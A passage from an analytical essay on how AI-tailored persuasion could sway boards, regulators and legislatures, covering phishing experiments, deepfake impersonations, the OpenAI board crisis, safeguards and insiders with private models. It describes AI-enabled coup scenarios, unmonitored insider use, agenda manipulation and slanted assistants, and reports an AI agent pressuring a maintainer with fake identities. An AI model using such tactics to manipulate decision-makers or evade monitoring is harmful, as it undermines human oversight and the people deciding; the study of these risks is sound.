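| Heiding and colleagues | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 | 3.7–4.1% | 10.0% | 24.2% |

Heiding and colleagues also tested AI emails that a person had checked and improved, and these got 56%. The human help made no detectable difference.

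The three experiments in the table used different models, people and emails, so they don't show that AI caught up with human experts and then fell behind again. The 54% result is also older than its publication date suggests, because the same click rates appear in a 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. That experiment used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the best models in 2024 but are far behind today's. A current model would probably match a human expert who has only a few minutes for each email, though these experiments don't test that.

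The results don't establish that AI and experts were equally effective in 2024 either. The 101 participants were split into four groups of only about 25, so the identical 54% click rates for AI and experts are compatible with a true difference of up to 28 points in either direction. The much larger gap between the generic emails and the rest is harder to attribute to chance, but it doesn't measure the value of tailoring, because the generic emails were ordinary phishing messages and may have been worse in every way.

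The recipients' expectations help explain why 54% of people clicked in one experiment and 10% in another. In the first, Heiding and colleagues recruited people around universities, mostly with the offer of a $5 gift card, and told them that they would get targeted marketing emails. Participants also stated their field of work when they signed up, so an email about that field was roughly what they had agreed to receive. The staff in the German experiment had already had phishing training, and a week earlier the university had told them to delete anything suspicious. People who expected neither marketing nor phishing would probably click at a rate between the two.

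Research on politicians has not gone as far as sending them messages. Hazell's *Spear Phishing with Large Language Models* (2023) used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write an individual message for each of more than 600 British members of Parliament. The messages looked realistic and cost a fraction of a cent each, but as Czybik and colleagues point out, none of the MPs received one. The study therefore shows that tailored messages are now cheap enough for fraudsters to target backbenchers who weren't previously worth an hour of their time. It didn't measure how many MPs would have clicked, or how many of the messages their staff would have deleted first.

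### Impersonating someone the target trusts

In real cases involving senior officials, attackers have mostly impersonated someone the target already knew, tailoring the sender more than the message. This is attractive because, as the previous section's example of the retired colleague shows, the same words are more persuasive from someone with nothing to gain.

In September 2024 Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, joined a video call with a deepfake, an AI-generated likeness of Dmytro Kuleba, who had until recently been Ukraine's foreign minister. The Cipher Brief's *Lawmakers 'Bullseye and Bait' in AI-Driven Deepfake Campaigns*, an opinion article, says that the impostor wanted sensitive information about Ukrainian weapons and that people briefed on the FBI's investigation thought the Russian government could be responsible. News reports at the time said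 that Cardin became suspicious when the caller pressed him with politically charged questions, and ended the call.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that someone had posed as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in messages and calls to senators, governors and business executives. Some heard a voice that sounded like hers. A few reportedly went along with it until the impostor asked a question whose answer Wiles would have known, or asked for money.

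Accounts of the third case differ. In mid-2025 an impostor used an AI-generated voice and text messages to pose as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief said the recordings "deceived at least five government officials and three foreign ministers". But news reports on the State Department's internal warning said the impostor had contacted at least five people, including the three foreign ministers. An official told the Associated Press that the attempts had been unsuccessful. The opinion article seems to have counted the ministers twice and assumed that everyone the impostor contacted was fooled.

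| Impersonation | Contacted | Fooled, at least briefly | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuleba, 2024 | One senator | Yes | He joined the call, then ended it |
| Wiles, 2025 | Senators, governors, executives | Some, according to news reports | Some replied; no public report of money sent |
| Rubio, 2025 | At least five people, including three foreign ministers | Not established | None reported |

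The table separates contact, belief and action because a headline about a "deepfake attack" could refer to any of them. The table is probably incomplete. These cases became public partly because somebody noticed the deception, but a successful impostor has no reason to announce it, and an official who has been fooled may never find out or may prefer not to say so.

Even so, the Cardin and Wiles cases followed a similar course. A familiar face or voice was enough to start a conversation, but requests that the real person would not have made then exposed the impostor. An impostor who asked only for things that the real Kuleba might have wanted could have lasted longer, but would also have gained less.

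AI agents can invent people as well as imitate real ones, as GoLaxy's fake personas were supposed to do. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a software project, who refused the agent's request.

### Why tailoring helps more with clicks

Tailoring may serve a different purpose in an email than in a debate. Participants in the opinion experiments had agreed to read or listen, so the AI already had their attention. An email competes with dozens of others, and the recipient decides within seconds whether it concerns her. An invitation to a conference on her own subject is more likely to seem relevant. If this explanation is right, a profile mainly helps the persuader get the recipient's attention, and adds much less once he has it.

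How much tailoring helps also depends on how many people the sender can target. Suppose a thief needs any one of 20 employees to click. If each clicks independently at the average rates from the German experiment, the thief has a 70% chance of getting at least one click with generic emails and an 89% chance with tailored ones. If he needs one particular employee to click, his chance is only 6% with a generic email and 10% with a tailored one. The tailored email will probably fail, and the recipient may become suspicious of the next one.

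### From a click to a vote

The director's vote on the merger differs from a click in nearly every way that matters to a persuader.

The research on attention in the previous section suggests that people examine arguments more carefully when the result will affect them. A person who clicks on a conference invitation thinks she is risking a few seconds, while the director knows that the merger could damage the company and her own reputation. A well-chosen subject line can get a click from someone who is clearing her inbox between meetings, but it has much less influence on someone who has had the deal papers for three weeks.

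She will also hear from other people before she votes. An employee who gets a phishing email usually decides alone, but the director sits with eight colleagues, four of whom already oppose the purchase and have every reason to point out a weak argument. She can also change her mind until the vote. While a phishing email has to mislead someone only until she clicks, a deceptive memo about the merger would have to hold up through several weeks of questions.

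A director also has to justify her decision. If she approves an acquisition that goes wrong, shareholders may ask her why, and a court might too, whereas nobody asks an employee why she opened an invitation. A mention of the employee's research is reason enough for her to click on a link, but a director couldn't give the board a reason like that for spending the company's money. Even if the executive's tailoring made her like the proposal, she would still need arguments she could repeat to people who hadn't received the tailored version.

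For these reasons, the gains from tailored phishing can't be assumed to apply to persuading directors. The petition experiments, which involved no deception, also showed a gap between actions and opinions. The approaches that changed the most opinions were not the ones that got the most signatures.

One objection is that a small action can lead to a larger one. In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported that Californian householders who had agreed to display a small road-safety sign were much more likely to accept a huge, ugly one in the front garden two weeks later. The executive might likewise ask the director to read a two-page summary, then to meet the other company's chief executive, and then to vote for the purchase. Each step could help him by giving her more information and making it a little more awkward to refuse. But the householders had knowingly agreed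 to the first request, and someone who finds out she was tricked into the first step is more likely to refuse the second. A merger is also much harder to agree to than a sign in the garden.

A more serious objection is that many consequential decisions are more like clicking a link than deciding how to vote. *Engineered Persuasion* notes that business email compromise, a fraud in which the attacker typically poses as a colleague or supplier to get a payment, causes the highest median losses among the phishing-related crimes it discusses. The employee who approves the payment only has to think the request is routine, and doesn't need to change any belief about the company's strategy.

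Public officials make decisions like this too. A deputy official may approve dozens of extensions and exemptions a week, alone and with a few minutes for each. Nobody will ask about most of them unless something goes wrong. Tailoring could greatly help an applicant whose request looks familiar and comes from a name she recognizes, even if it would never change her view of the rules. The phishing results are a better guide to her decisions than to the director's vote. The German experiment gives some reason for caution even here, since tailoring had little effect on the people with the longest profiles.

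## How one changed mind affects a collective decision

In the merger example, the retired bank examiner decides the result because the other eight directors are evenly split and have made up their minds. If there is a 50% chance that she will vote yes, there is a 50% chance that the company will buy its rival, and each percentage point the executive adds to the first chance adds one to the second. On most boards, some members are only likely to support a motion and others only likely to oppose it, and how much a persuader gains by persuading one of them depends on how the others vote.

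### A board of seven

Suppose a board of seven needs four votes to pass a motion. Three members are certain to vote yes. One is undecided, with a 50% chance of voting yes, and each of the remaining three opposes the motion but has a 5% chance of voting for it. If all seven vote independently, the motion fails only when the undecided member and all three opponents vote no. It therefore passes with probability

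1 − 0.50 × 0.95³ ≈ 57.1%.

The table shows what happens if a persuader adds ten percentage points to one member's chance of voting yes.

| Member persuaded | Her chance of voting yes | Chance that the motion passes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 57.1% | – |
| The undecided member | 50% → 60% | 65.7% | 8.6 points |
| One opponent | 5% → 15% | 61.6% | 4.5 points |

The gain is ten points multiplied by the probability that the member is pivotal, meaning that her vote changes the result given how the others vote. The undecided member is pivotal when all three opponents vote no, which happens 85.7% of the time. An opponent is pivotal only 45.1% of the time, because the other two opponents and the undecided member must all vote no.

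Choosing the right person to persuade nearly doubles the gain, while tailoring the message usually adds little. An AI that has read a board's emails may therefore be more useful for identifying undecided members than for working out what to say to them.

The ten points are an assumption, though. Persuasion experiments mostly measure opinions on a scale, and a director who moves from 30 to 40 out of 100 may vote no either way. Tripling an opponent's chance of voting yes is also probably harder than raising an undecided member's by a fifth. In Zelizer's experiment on legislators, the briefings had almost no effect on members who rarely backed a bill's sponsor.

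Each of the three certain supporters is pivotal 49.6% of the time, slightly more often than an opponent, so the persuader could lose the decision by offending one of them.

### When members influence each other

Real directors talk before they vote, and some follow others. How much this helps a persuader depends on how many votes he is short. The motion above needs only one more vote, so if the undecided member votes yes, any other votes she brings are surplus. If the opponents would vote yes only when she did, the motion would pass exactly when she supported it, 50% of the time. Raising her chance of voting yes by ten percentage points would then raise the motion's chance of passing by the full ten points.

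Members' influence on one another matters far more when the motion is two votes short. If the same board needed five votes and its members voted independently, the motion would pass only 7.5% of the time, and raising the undecided member's chance of voting yes by ten points would add 1.4 points. If her support raised each opponent's chance from 5% to 30%, the motion would pass 33% of the time, and the same increase would add 6.5 points. The 30% is invented, but Zelizer did find that legislators follow one another. Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s suggest one reason. People who faced a unanimous group often agreed with its obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, but they did so only about a quarter as often when they had a single ally.

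Colleagues can also undo the persuader's work. If the undecided member repeats the persuader's best argument to a colleague who can rebut it, and the rebuttal takes away half of the ten points, the gain falls from 8.6 points to 4.3.

A persuasion campaign can make a motion less likely to pass if members notice it. Suppose the persuader raises the undecided member's chance of voting yes from 50% to 60%, but a supporter who was certain to vote yes hears how he did it and becomes only 80% likely to do so. The motion now passes 54.3% of the time, less than if he had not tried to persuade anyone. A drop of about 15 points in that supporter's chance of voting yes is enough to cancel the gain.

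### Boards, regulators, commissions and legislatures

The next table compares four kinds of deciding body, based mainly on American practice.

| Body | Who is pivotal | Who filters what reaches her | Who argues back | What reasons go on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Often one or two undecided directors | Executives, who prepare the board papers | Other directors, outside advisers | Brief minutes |
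| Regulator with a single head | The head | Career staff and lawyers | Staff, affected companies, other departments | A published explanation that a court can review |
| Multi-member commission | Usually a member between two party blocs | Her own advisers, and the chair, who sets the agenda | Fellow commissioners, outside parties | A published decision, with any dissents |
| Legislature | A few members in the middle or at odds with their party | Aides, committee staff, party leaders | Opponents, journalists, voters | A public vote, usually without required reasons |

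A company board seems the most exposed to persuasion by an insider, because the people who want the deal also write the papers the directors read. In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a Chicago company, approved its sale at a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom. He didn't need profiles of the directors to persuade them. None of them had read the agreement, and the Delaware Supreme Court held in 1985 that they had been grossly negligent. Boards now tend to hire bankers and lawyers before they approve a merger, but executives still have a large say in what those advisers see.

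When a single head makes the decision, raising the chance that she favors an outcome by ten percentage points raises the chance of that outcome by ten points, the largest effect in any of these bodies. But a persuader has to get past her staff, and even if she changes her mind, she needs reasons that her staff can write down. An American agency that issues a rule has to answer the significant objections to it, and a court can strike the rule down if the explanation is poor. An argument that appeals only to her personally won't survive that process, though it might be enough for a waiver that nobody will challenge.

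Changing a commission's decision can be easier by appointing a new member than by persuading a sitting one. The US Federal Communications Commission was split two to two between the parties from January 2021 until September 2023. The Democrats wanted to restore rules that stop internet providers from favouring some traffic over others. They got their third vote when the Senate confirmed a new commissioner, and the following month the commission voted three to two to begin work on the rules.

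A single legislator usually has little effect on the outcome of a vote. If 99 members each had a 50% chance of voting yes, raising one member's chance by ten points would raise the chance of passage by only 0.8 points. One legislator matters more when party discipline leaves only a few votes in doubt. In July 2017 the US Senate rejected a partial repeal of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health-insurance law, by 51 votes to 49. John McCain's late "no" became famous, but two other Republicans had also voted against their party. If any one of the three had switched, the Senate would have tied and the vice president could have broken the tie to pass the bill. The vice president had talked to McCain for a long time on the Senate floor that night but failed to persuade him.

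### The OpenAI board in November 2023

On 16 November 2023 four of the six directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Four votes out of six is the smallest possible majority, so the vote would have failed without any one of the four. On 20 November Sutskever changed sides, and by the end of the next day the board had agreed to take Altman back.

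No one has alleged that AI helped persuade Sutskever. The case is useful because so much of it is public, partly through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

Sutskever's original vote was not impulsive. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year and wrote a 52-page document for the independent directors accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying", as Business Standard's *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reports. He has said under oath that much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that it did not occur to him to check it with the other people involved. (A law firm's review later concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.)

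The best account of the following days is a New York Times reconstruction based on interviews with more than 25 people, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. It lets readers roughly separate the kinds of influence that came before Sutskever's reversal.

| Kind of influence | What happened |
|---|---|
| Argument | On Friday an executive told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die |
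| Personal appeal | On Sunday night Brockman's wife, Anna, tugged Sutskever's arm in tears and urged him to reconsider |
| Staff pressure | On Friday executives threatened to leave; by Monday morning more than 700 of 770 employees had signed a letter warning that they might go to Microsoft unless the board resigned |
| Investor pressure | On Saturday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, backed Altman; late on Sunday its chief executive announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman and invited their colleagues to follow |

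Sutskever explained his decision in testimony in May 2026: "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). That fear could equally have come from the executives' argument, the staff pressure or the investor pressure, because the three were hard to tell apart. The executives argued that the company would die without Altman, and they and their colleagues could make that happen. In the terms of *Online Manipulation*, they were changing the directors' options more than their understanding. By Monday, it no longer looked possible to save the company without reversing Altman's dismissal.

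The accounts of Microsoft's role don't quite match. Hemmadi (2026), in *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*, places the reversal after Microsoft's offer to hire the staff. Sutskever testified that he avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not initially know about the offer. But the letter he signed on Monday mentioned Microsoft, so he presumably knew by then. The offer would have mattered even if he had never heard of it, because it gave his colleagues somewhere to go and made their threat to leave believable.

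Anna Brockman's appeal to Sutskever, who had officiated at her wedding to Brockman, is the closest example in the story of persuasion that drew on a relationship. According to the reconstruction, he "stood stone-faced", which suggests that she failed. The Wall Street Journal, however, reported at the time that he changed sides after emotional conversations with her and with employees. Both accounts could be true, because he may have shown no reaction and thought about it later. By the next morning he also had the letter and Microsoft's announcement to consider, and no evidence separates their effects from hers.

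He seems to have changed his vote without changing his mind about Altman. In 2026 he still described the conduct that had troubled him as "not conducive to any grand goal". He did change his estimate of the dismissal's consequences, and has said under oath that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about it either way. Toner heard the same argument about the company's survival on Friday and replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission of making sure that AI benefited humanity. Further evidence that OpenAI was about to collapse would not have settled that disagreement.

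His testimony also has weaknesses. He gave it two and a half years later, while holding OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion, though he has denied worrying about his shares that weekend. People sometimes misjudge their own motives, and wanting to save the company is a more comfortable explanation than giving in to colleagues' anger.

The directors might have faced less pressure if they had explained why they dismissed Altman. Publicly, they said only that he had not been consistently candid with them, and their lawyer advised them to say little more. Fortune (2023) reported that the staff letter accused them of failing to provide evidence. At the trial, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, according to Fortune (2026). Such a pattern would have been hard to explain to 770 people over a weekend, even if it was a good reason to dismiss him.

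Sutskever's reversal probably didn't decide the outcome by itself. After Altman and Brockman left the board, four directors remained, and the three independents could still outvote him. They gave way because they faced the same pressure he did. His signature may have discouraged them further, but more than 500 people had already signed by the time Fortune reported his reversal. If someone had persuaded only Sutskever, and the staff and Microsoft had stayed quiet, the board would have been three to one against Altman.

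Murati may have mattered more, although she had no vote and a persuader who considered only voters would have overlooked her. She supplied much of the case against Altman, then told the board she could not continue as interim chief executive and joined the effort to bring him back. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage, relays her view that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, and Toner's description of her as someone who was watching to see how things would go without realizing that she was deciding the outcome.

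### Protections and the evidence for them

Researchers have tested several ways of protecting people from persuasion, but almost always on members of the public. No published trial appears to have tested any of the protections in this table on officials or directors facing AI persuasion.

| Protection | What it might stop | Whom researchers have tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI text | Undisclosed use of AI | The public |
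| Warnings and training | Unnoticed tailoring, phishing | The public, hospital staff |
| Confirming identity through a second channel | Impersonation | Nobody, though officials already do it |
| Logging contacts | Secret or contradictory approaches | Nobody, though some regulators require it |
| Hearing an opposing case | Omissions and one-sided arguments | Students and managers |
| Waiting before a vote | Effects that fade | The public, indirectly |
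| The target's own AI | Omissions and false claims | Members of the public, on a different task |

The clearest evidence is about labelling, and it is discouraging. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 American adults a message written by GPT-4o in support of one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing.

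Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, though there was no control group that received no message. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96), so it is unlikely to have removed more than about a fifth of the effect. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so the result isn't due to people missing or doubting it.

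A label may work better on a director than it did on the average survey participant. Older participants responded about 3 points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one, and directors and senior legislators tend to be older than the average participant. Gallegos and colleagues also chose issues on which few people had firm opinions, and instructed GPT-4o to rely on evidence and expert endorsement. They suspect that a label might weaken a message more if it sounds personal or targets a specific group, and a memo built from ten years of a director's speeches fits that description.

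Earlier studies disagree about whether labeling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI rather than a human. It also describes personality-tailored messages for which disclosure made little difference. The disagreement probably comes partly from the difference between rating a message as persuasive and being persuaded by it. An experiment by Esther Boissin, Thomas Costello and colleagues (2025) measured beliefs directly. Conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories whether the researchers described it as an AI or as a human expert.

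The director may learn little from a label identifying the memo as AI-written, since AI may have partly written half the documents she reads by now. She would learn much more from knowing that the executive commissioned it and had the model study her, and from knowing what he asked it to achieve.

Warnings are meant to tell people that someone is targeting them, but Carrella and colleagues found that people can know an advert is targeted and still be persuaded by it. Training against phishing has also had disappointing results. In a 2025 study of more than 19,000 employees of a Californian health system, trained staff fell for simulated phishing emails only about two percentage points less often than untrained staff.

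Confirming a caller's identity through a second channel is sounder in principle, because it doesn't depend on the target noticing anything odd. She hangs up and rings the person back on a number she already has. The evidence comes from individual cases, one of which shows how the method can fail. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong doubted an email that claimed to come from the company's finance chief, then joined a video call on which the finance chief and several colleagues appeared. All of them were deepfakes, and he paid out about $25 million. The call didn't work as a check because the criminals had set it up themselves. Even a proper check wouldn't help the bank examiner, because the executive really did send the memo.

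A log of contacts could help her more. For many kinds of pending decisions, the Federal Communications Commission already requires outsiders to file a summary of what they tell its staff. A board could go further and require that anything an executive sends to one director about a merger go to all nine. If he has told her that the deal is cautious and told a bolder colleague that it is daring, they will find out. He would also have to write for all nine directors at once, which removes most of the benefit of having a profile of one. This is only a proposal, and it would not capture informal conversations. Public logs would also help anyone who wants to map an official's relationships, because they record whom she meets.

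The evidence for hearing an opposing case is stronger. In experiments in the 1980s, David Schweiger and colleagues had groups of students, and later managers, work on business problems. Groups that had to argue against a proposal, or debate two rival ones, generally made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. The consensus groups enjoyed the work more, which may explain why boards don't routinely argue opposing cases. A good opponent would also bring up the omitted pension shortfall.

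OpenAI's directors voted without hearing Altman's side. Sutskever testified that he kept the document from Altman because he believed Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear. Sutskever may have been right, since asking someone for their side warns them and gives them time to campaign as well as to answer.

Delaying a vote could weaken the effects of AI persuasion, which fade over time. In one follow-up, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. If that applied to the undecided member of the seven-person board, a month's delay would cut the gain on the motion from 8.6 points to about 3.4. But nobody has tested a compulsory delay on a deciding body, and a persuader can use the month to repeat the message. A delay also does nothing against pressure that grows, such as the threat to OpenAI's board, which was stronger on Monday than it had been on Friday.

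Making officials explain their decisions is a possible safeguard, and most of the bodies above do it to some extent. Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan tested a version of this in survey experiments in Denmark, where some participants had to justify how they had judged information about public services. Politicians who had to do so relied more on their existing political attitudes and less on the information. That might make them harder to persuade, but it would make them resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

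The director could also ask her own AI to check the memo. It could compare each figure with the deal documents, list what the memo leaves out, and write the strongest case against the purchase. In the most relevant study, by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), people answered questions about a story they could not read while two AI models argued for different answers. They chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. But each question had a right answer that a debater could prove by quoting the story, while nobody can look up whether a merger will succeed.

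Her AI can find the pension shortfall only if someone has given it the pension documents. Chatbots can also be too accommodating, so if she asks vaguely for its opinion of the memo, it may do little more than agree with what she already thinks. She would do better to ask it for the three best reasons to vote no, and then put those reasons to the executive in front of the other eight directors.

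## Insiders with private access to a stronger model

So far the executive in the merger example has used a model that the director and her advisers could also use. Now suppose that his company develops AI and that he is an insider, meaning someone with earlier or greater access to its models than the public has. He gives the director's emails to a model that she has never seen and may not know exists.

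Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a much larger version of this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They argue that a few company leaders or officials, or even just one, could take over a country, including an established democracy, if they had exclusive access to AI that surpassed top human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. In one scenario, a head of state with such access wins landslide elections through targeted messaging, prosecutes opponents selectively and finally dissolves the legislature.

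The scenario assumes AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2025, and many of the paper's other routes to a coup depend on automated weapons. But someone who wants control of a company, or a favourable ruling from a regulator, doesn't need an army. For that narrower aim, the argument would go like this:

1. An AI company has a model that is much better at persuasion and planning than anything other people can use.
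2. An insider can use it for his own purposes without anyone noticing.
3. Only a few people could stop him, and he knows who they are.
4. Persuasion tailored by the model will win over enough of them.

### How much better the private model is

AI companies have stronger models than the public, at least for a while. According to Forethought, they were already using models internally for months before releasing them. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, described significant advances in coding and cybersecurity in Astra, a model the company had not yet released. OpenAI began releasing Astra the following month.

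But better coding doesn't necessarily make a model more persuasive. In the 76,977-person study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model made it about 1.6 points more persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade could help more, raising the effect by as much as 51%. An insider who can retrain a model may therefore have a larger advantage than one who gets the next model early.

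A stronger model might also make better use of a profile. Under the earlier formula for choosing the best of ten memos, with effects that vary by 3 points, raising the correlation between predicted and true effects from 0.3 to 0.4 would add

(0.4 − 0.3) × 3 × 1.54 ≈ 0.5 points.

These estimates don't cover strategy, such as deciding whom to approach, in what order and with what offer. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said he expects AI to become good at this later than at coding or mathematics. A political plan can take months to produce results, and it is hard to tell afterwards why it worked, whereas a program can be tested by running it. Forethought also acknowledges that it isn't clear how far AI will surpass people at campaigning, deal-making and strategy.

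Even a lead of a few weeks could matter, because the executive needs to win only one vote. Releasing the model may not end his advantage, because employees can often use versions with fewer restrictions than the public gets. He could also use a short lead to get a longer one, for example by persuading the board to keep the next model private.

### Using it without anyone noticing

Davidson told AXRP that AI companies will have exclusive access "by default", whereas a head of state would have to intervene in a company to get it. Forethought expects access within companies to narrow as models become more dangerous. A chief executive might still demand an unmonitored version, arguing that monitoring slows him down or creates legal risk, and his employees would find it hard to refuse.

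An executive might not need special permission to use the model to persuade a board. Executives regularly prepare for board meetings, so a request for help with a presentation to nine directors would look routine. The same request could include a profile of each director and a question about which facts to leave out.

An executive with private access to a stronger model may value the secrecy it gives him more than its extra persuasiveness. If he asked his staff to study a director's weaknesses, someone might object or warn the director. With a model, he can do the work alone. Forethought makes a similar argument about secret weapons programmes, which until now have needed human workers who could expose them. A profile of a director takes far less work than a weapon, so a determined executive could always have written one himself, but AI lets him profile every director, and the regulators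 too, without telling anyone.

### How many people he has to win over

Only a few people hold the formal power to stop an insider. A board might have nine members, and an agency might have one head. Whether the small number helps him depends on how many of them he needs to persuade.

Suppose he has a 60% chance of winning over each person he approaches, independently of the others. If he needs one more vote and any of five directors could supply it, he gets it with probability

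1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%.

If he needs the board's chair, the head of safety, the largest investor and a regulator all to agree, his chance is

0.6⁴ ≈ 13%.

A company is therefore much safer from the insider if several people each have a veto than if he can approach one person after another until someone gives him the vote he needs, even if everyone is equally easy to persuade. The 60% figure is invented and probably generous.

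The list may also include people who have no vote. In the OpenAI board case, employees and an investor pushed the directors into reversing their decision, though none of them had a vote. Forethought worries that this kind of check will weaken as companies replace researchers with AI. A company that no longer needs most of its staff has less reason to fear that they will leave.

### What an insider has besides the model

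An insider also has advantages that an outsider with the same model would lack.

| Advantage | What he can do with it | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Private records | Learn what a director argued in closed meetings | It can read all of them in minutes |
| An existing relationship | Get an answer, and learn from it | Suggestions about what to raise next |
| Control of agendas and briefing papers | Choose the options, their order and the facts she sees | Predictions of which choices favour him |
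| A legitimate reason to talk | Approach her without arousing suspicion | Almost nothing |

Someone who controls the agenda can win a decision without changing anyone's mind. Suppose the nine directors fall into three groups of three, and the board can buy the rival, form a partnership with it or do nothing.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Buy | Partnership | Nothing |
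| B | Partnership | Nothing | Buy |
| C | Nothing | Buy | Partnership |

The executive wants to buy. If the board first votes between buying and doing nothing, groups B and C defeat the purchase by six votes to three. So he has the board vote first between the partnership and doing nothing, and the partnership wins with the votes of groups A and B. The board then votes between the partnership and buying, and groups A and C vote to buy. He gets the purchase without lying or changing anyone's preferences.

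Real boards rarely divide this neatly, and directors who see what he is doing can vote tactically or ask for a different order. A model could help by working out the directors' preferences from old minutes, but an executive who knows his board could do the same without one.

Access to the target is probably the largest advantage. Suppose a memo from a public model shifts a director's opinion by 6 points, roughly the effect of a GPT-4o message in the 76,977-person study, and a memo from a private model trained with ten times the computing power shifts it by 7.6. The director reads everything the executive sends but has only a 10% chance of reading a stranger's memo. The table shows the average gain in points.

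| | Public model | Private model |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Insider | 6.0 | 7.6 |

On these partly invented numbers, an outsider would gain far more by becoming an insider than by getting the private model. But the private model would help an insider ten times as much as it would help an outsider, because the director reads what the insider sends.

Without AI, the executive would still have his access, his records and his control of the board papers. Van Gorkom got the Trans Union board to approve the company's sale after a talk of only 20 minutes, and chief executives were winning over directors long before chatbots existed. A capable human aide could write the executive a good memo. He would mainly lose speed, secrecy and the ability to prepare for many people at once.

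### Opponents, delivery and suspicion

The executive's opponents can use AI too. On the podcast, host Daniel Filan asked why other people wouldn't use powerful AI to stop someone using it to do harm. They might, but their AI would be worse if that person had exclusive access to a stronger model. Even so, an opponent with a slightly weaker model can still find the omitted pension shortfall, and exposing an omission may take very little skill once somebody is looking for it. The danger is greater if nobody on the other side realizes there is a contest.

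He also has to deliver the model's arguments himself, and when he speaks to her across a table, he loses most of AI's advantage in the volume of information it can present. Coaching may not make up for this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the coached debaters made 54% more factual claims than before but became only about 1 point more persuasive, a gain that could be due to chance. A stronger model might coach better. A written memo avoids the problem, as does a plan that depends on timing or the agenda rather than eloquence.

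The director expects an insider to argue for his own project and will discount what he says. A private model can't remove that suspicion, however well it writes. He might get around it by having someone else make the argument, such as an adviser she trusts, or by influencing the AI assistant she consults for a second opinion.

### Slanted assistants

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. Organizations that can best afford and deploy the strongest systems might beat their rivals. Or, if both sides have equal access, the company that supplies the systems could gain power, because it can decide which positions its models will argue for. For instance, a regulator and a company might rent the same assistant and find that it argues well against regulation but poorly for it.

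The same paper notes that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with better-funded rivals. But it would not help them on questions where the supplier had slanted the model against them.

Experiments have shown that biased AI writing assistants can change their users' opinions. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant based on GPT-3 that favoured one side. Their posts and their answers to a later survey leaned towards that side. In later experiments with more than 2,500 people, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found similar effects on issues such as the death penalty. Warning people about the bias did not detectably reduce the effect.

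A 2025 experiment by Jillian Fisher and colleagues comes closer to an official's work. About 300 Americans played a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, welfare and veterans' services, and could discuss the decision with a chatbot. People who used a liberal or conservative chatbot shifted their budgets toward its politics, even when those conflicted with their own party's. But they were playing a role, and a real mayor would also have heard from the police chief and the schools.

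An assistant may persuade people without being instructed to. Yujin Potter and colleagues (2024) had 935 American voters discuss the presidential candidates with one of three ordinary chatbots, all of which leaned towards Joe Biden. Over five exchanges, Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

Directors and officials use assistants like these to summarize papers and draft questions. No published experiment appears to have tested a slanted assistant on them. But the source problem that weakens the executive's memo would help a slanted assistant, because a director who wrongly believes her assistant is neutral will trust its recommendation as she would that of a colleague with nothing to gain.

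Slanting an assistant is harder than writing a memo because other people can examine the assistant. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the change was clumsy. A subtle slant on a few questions about AI regulation might go unnoticed for much longer.

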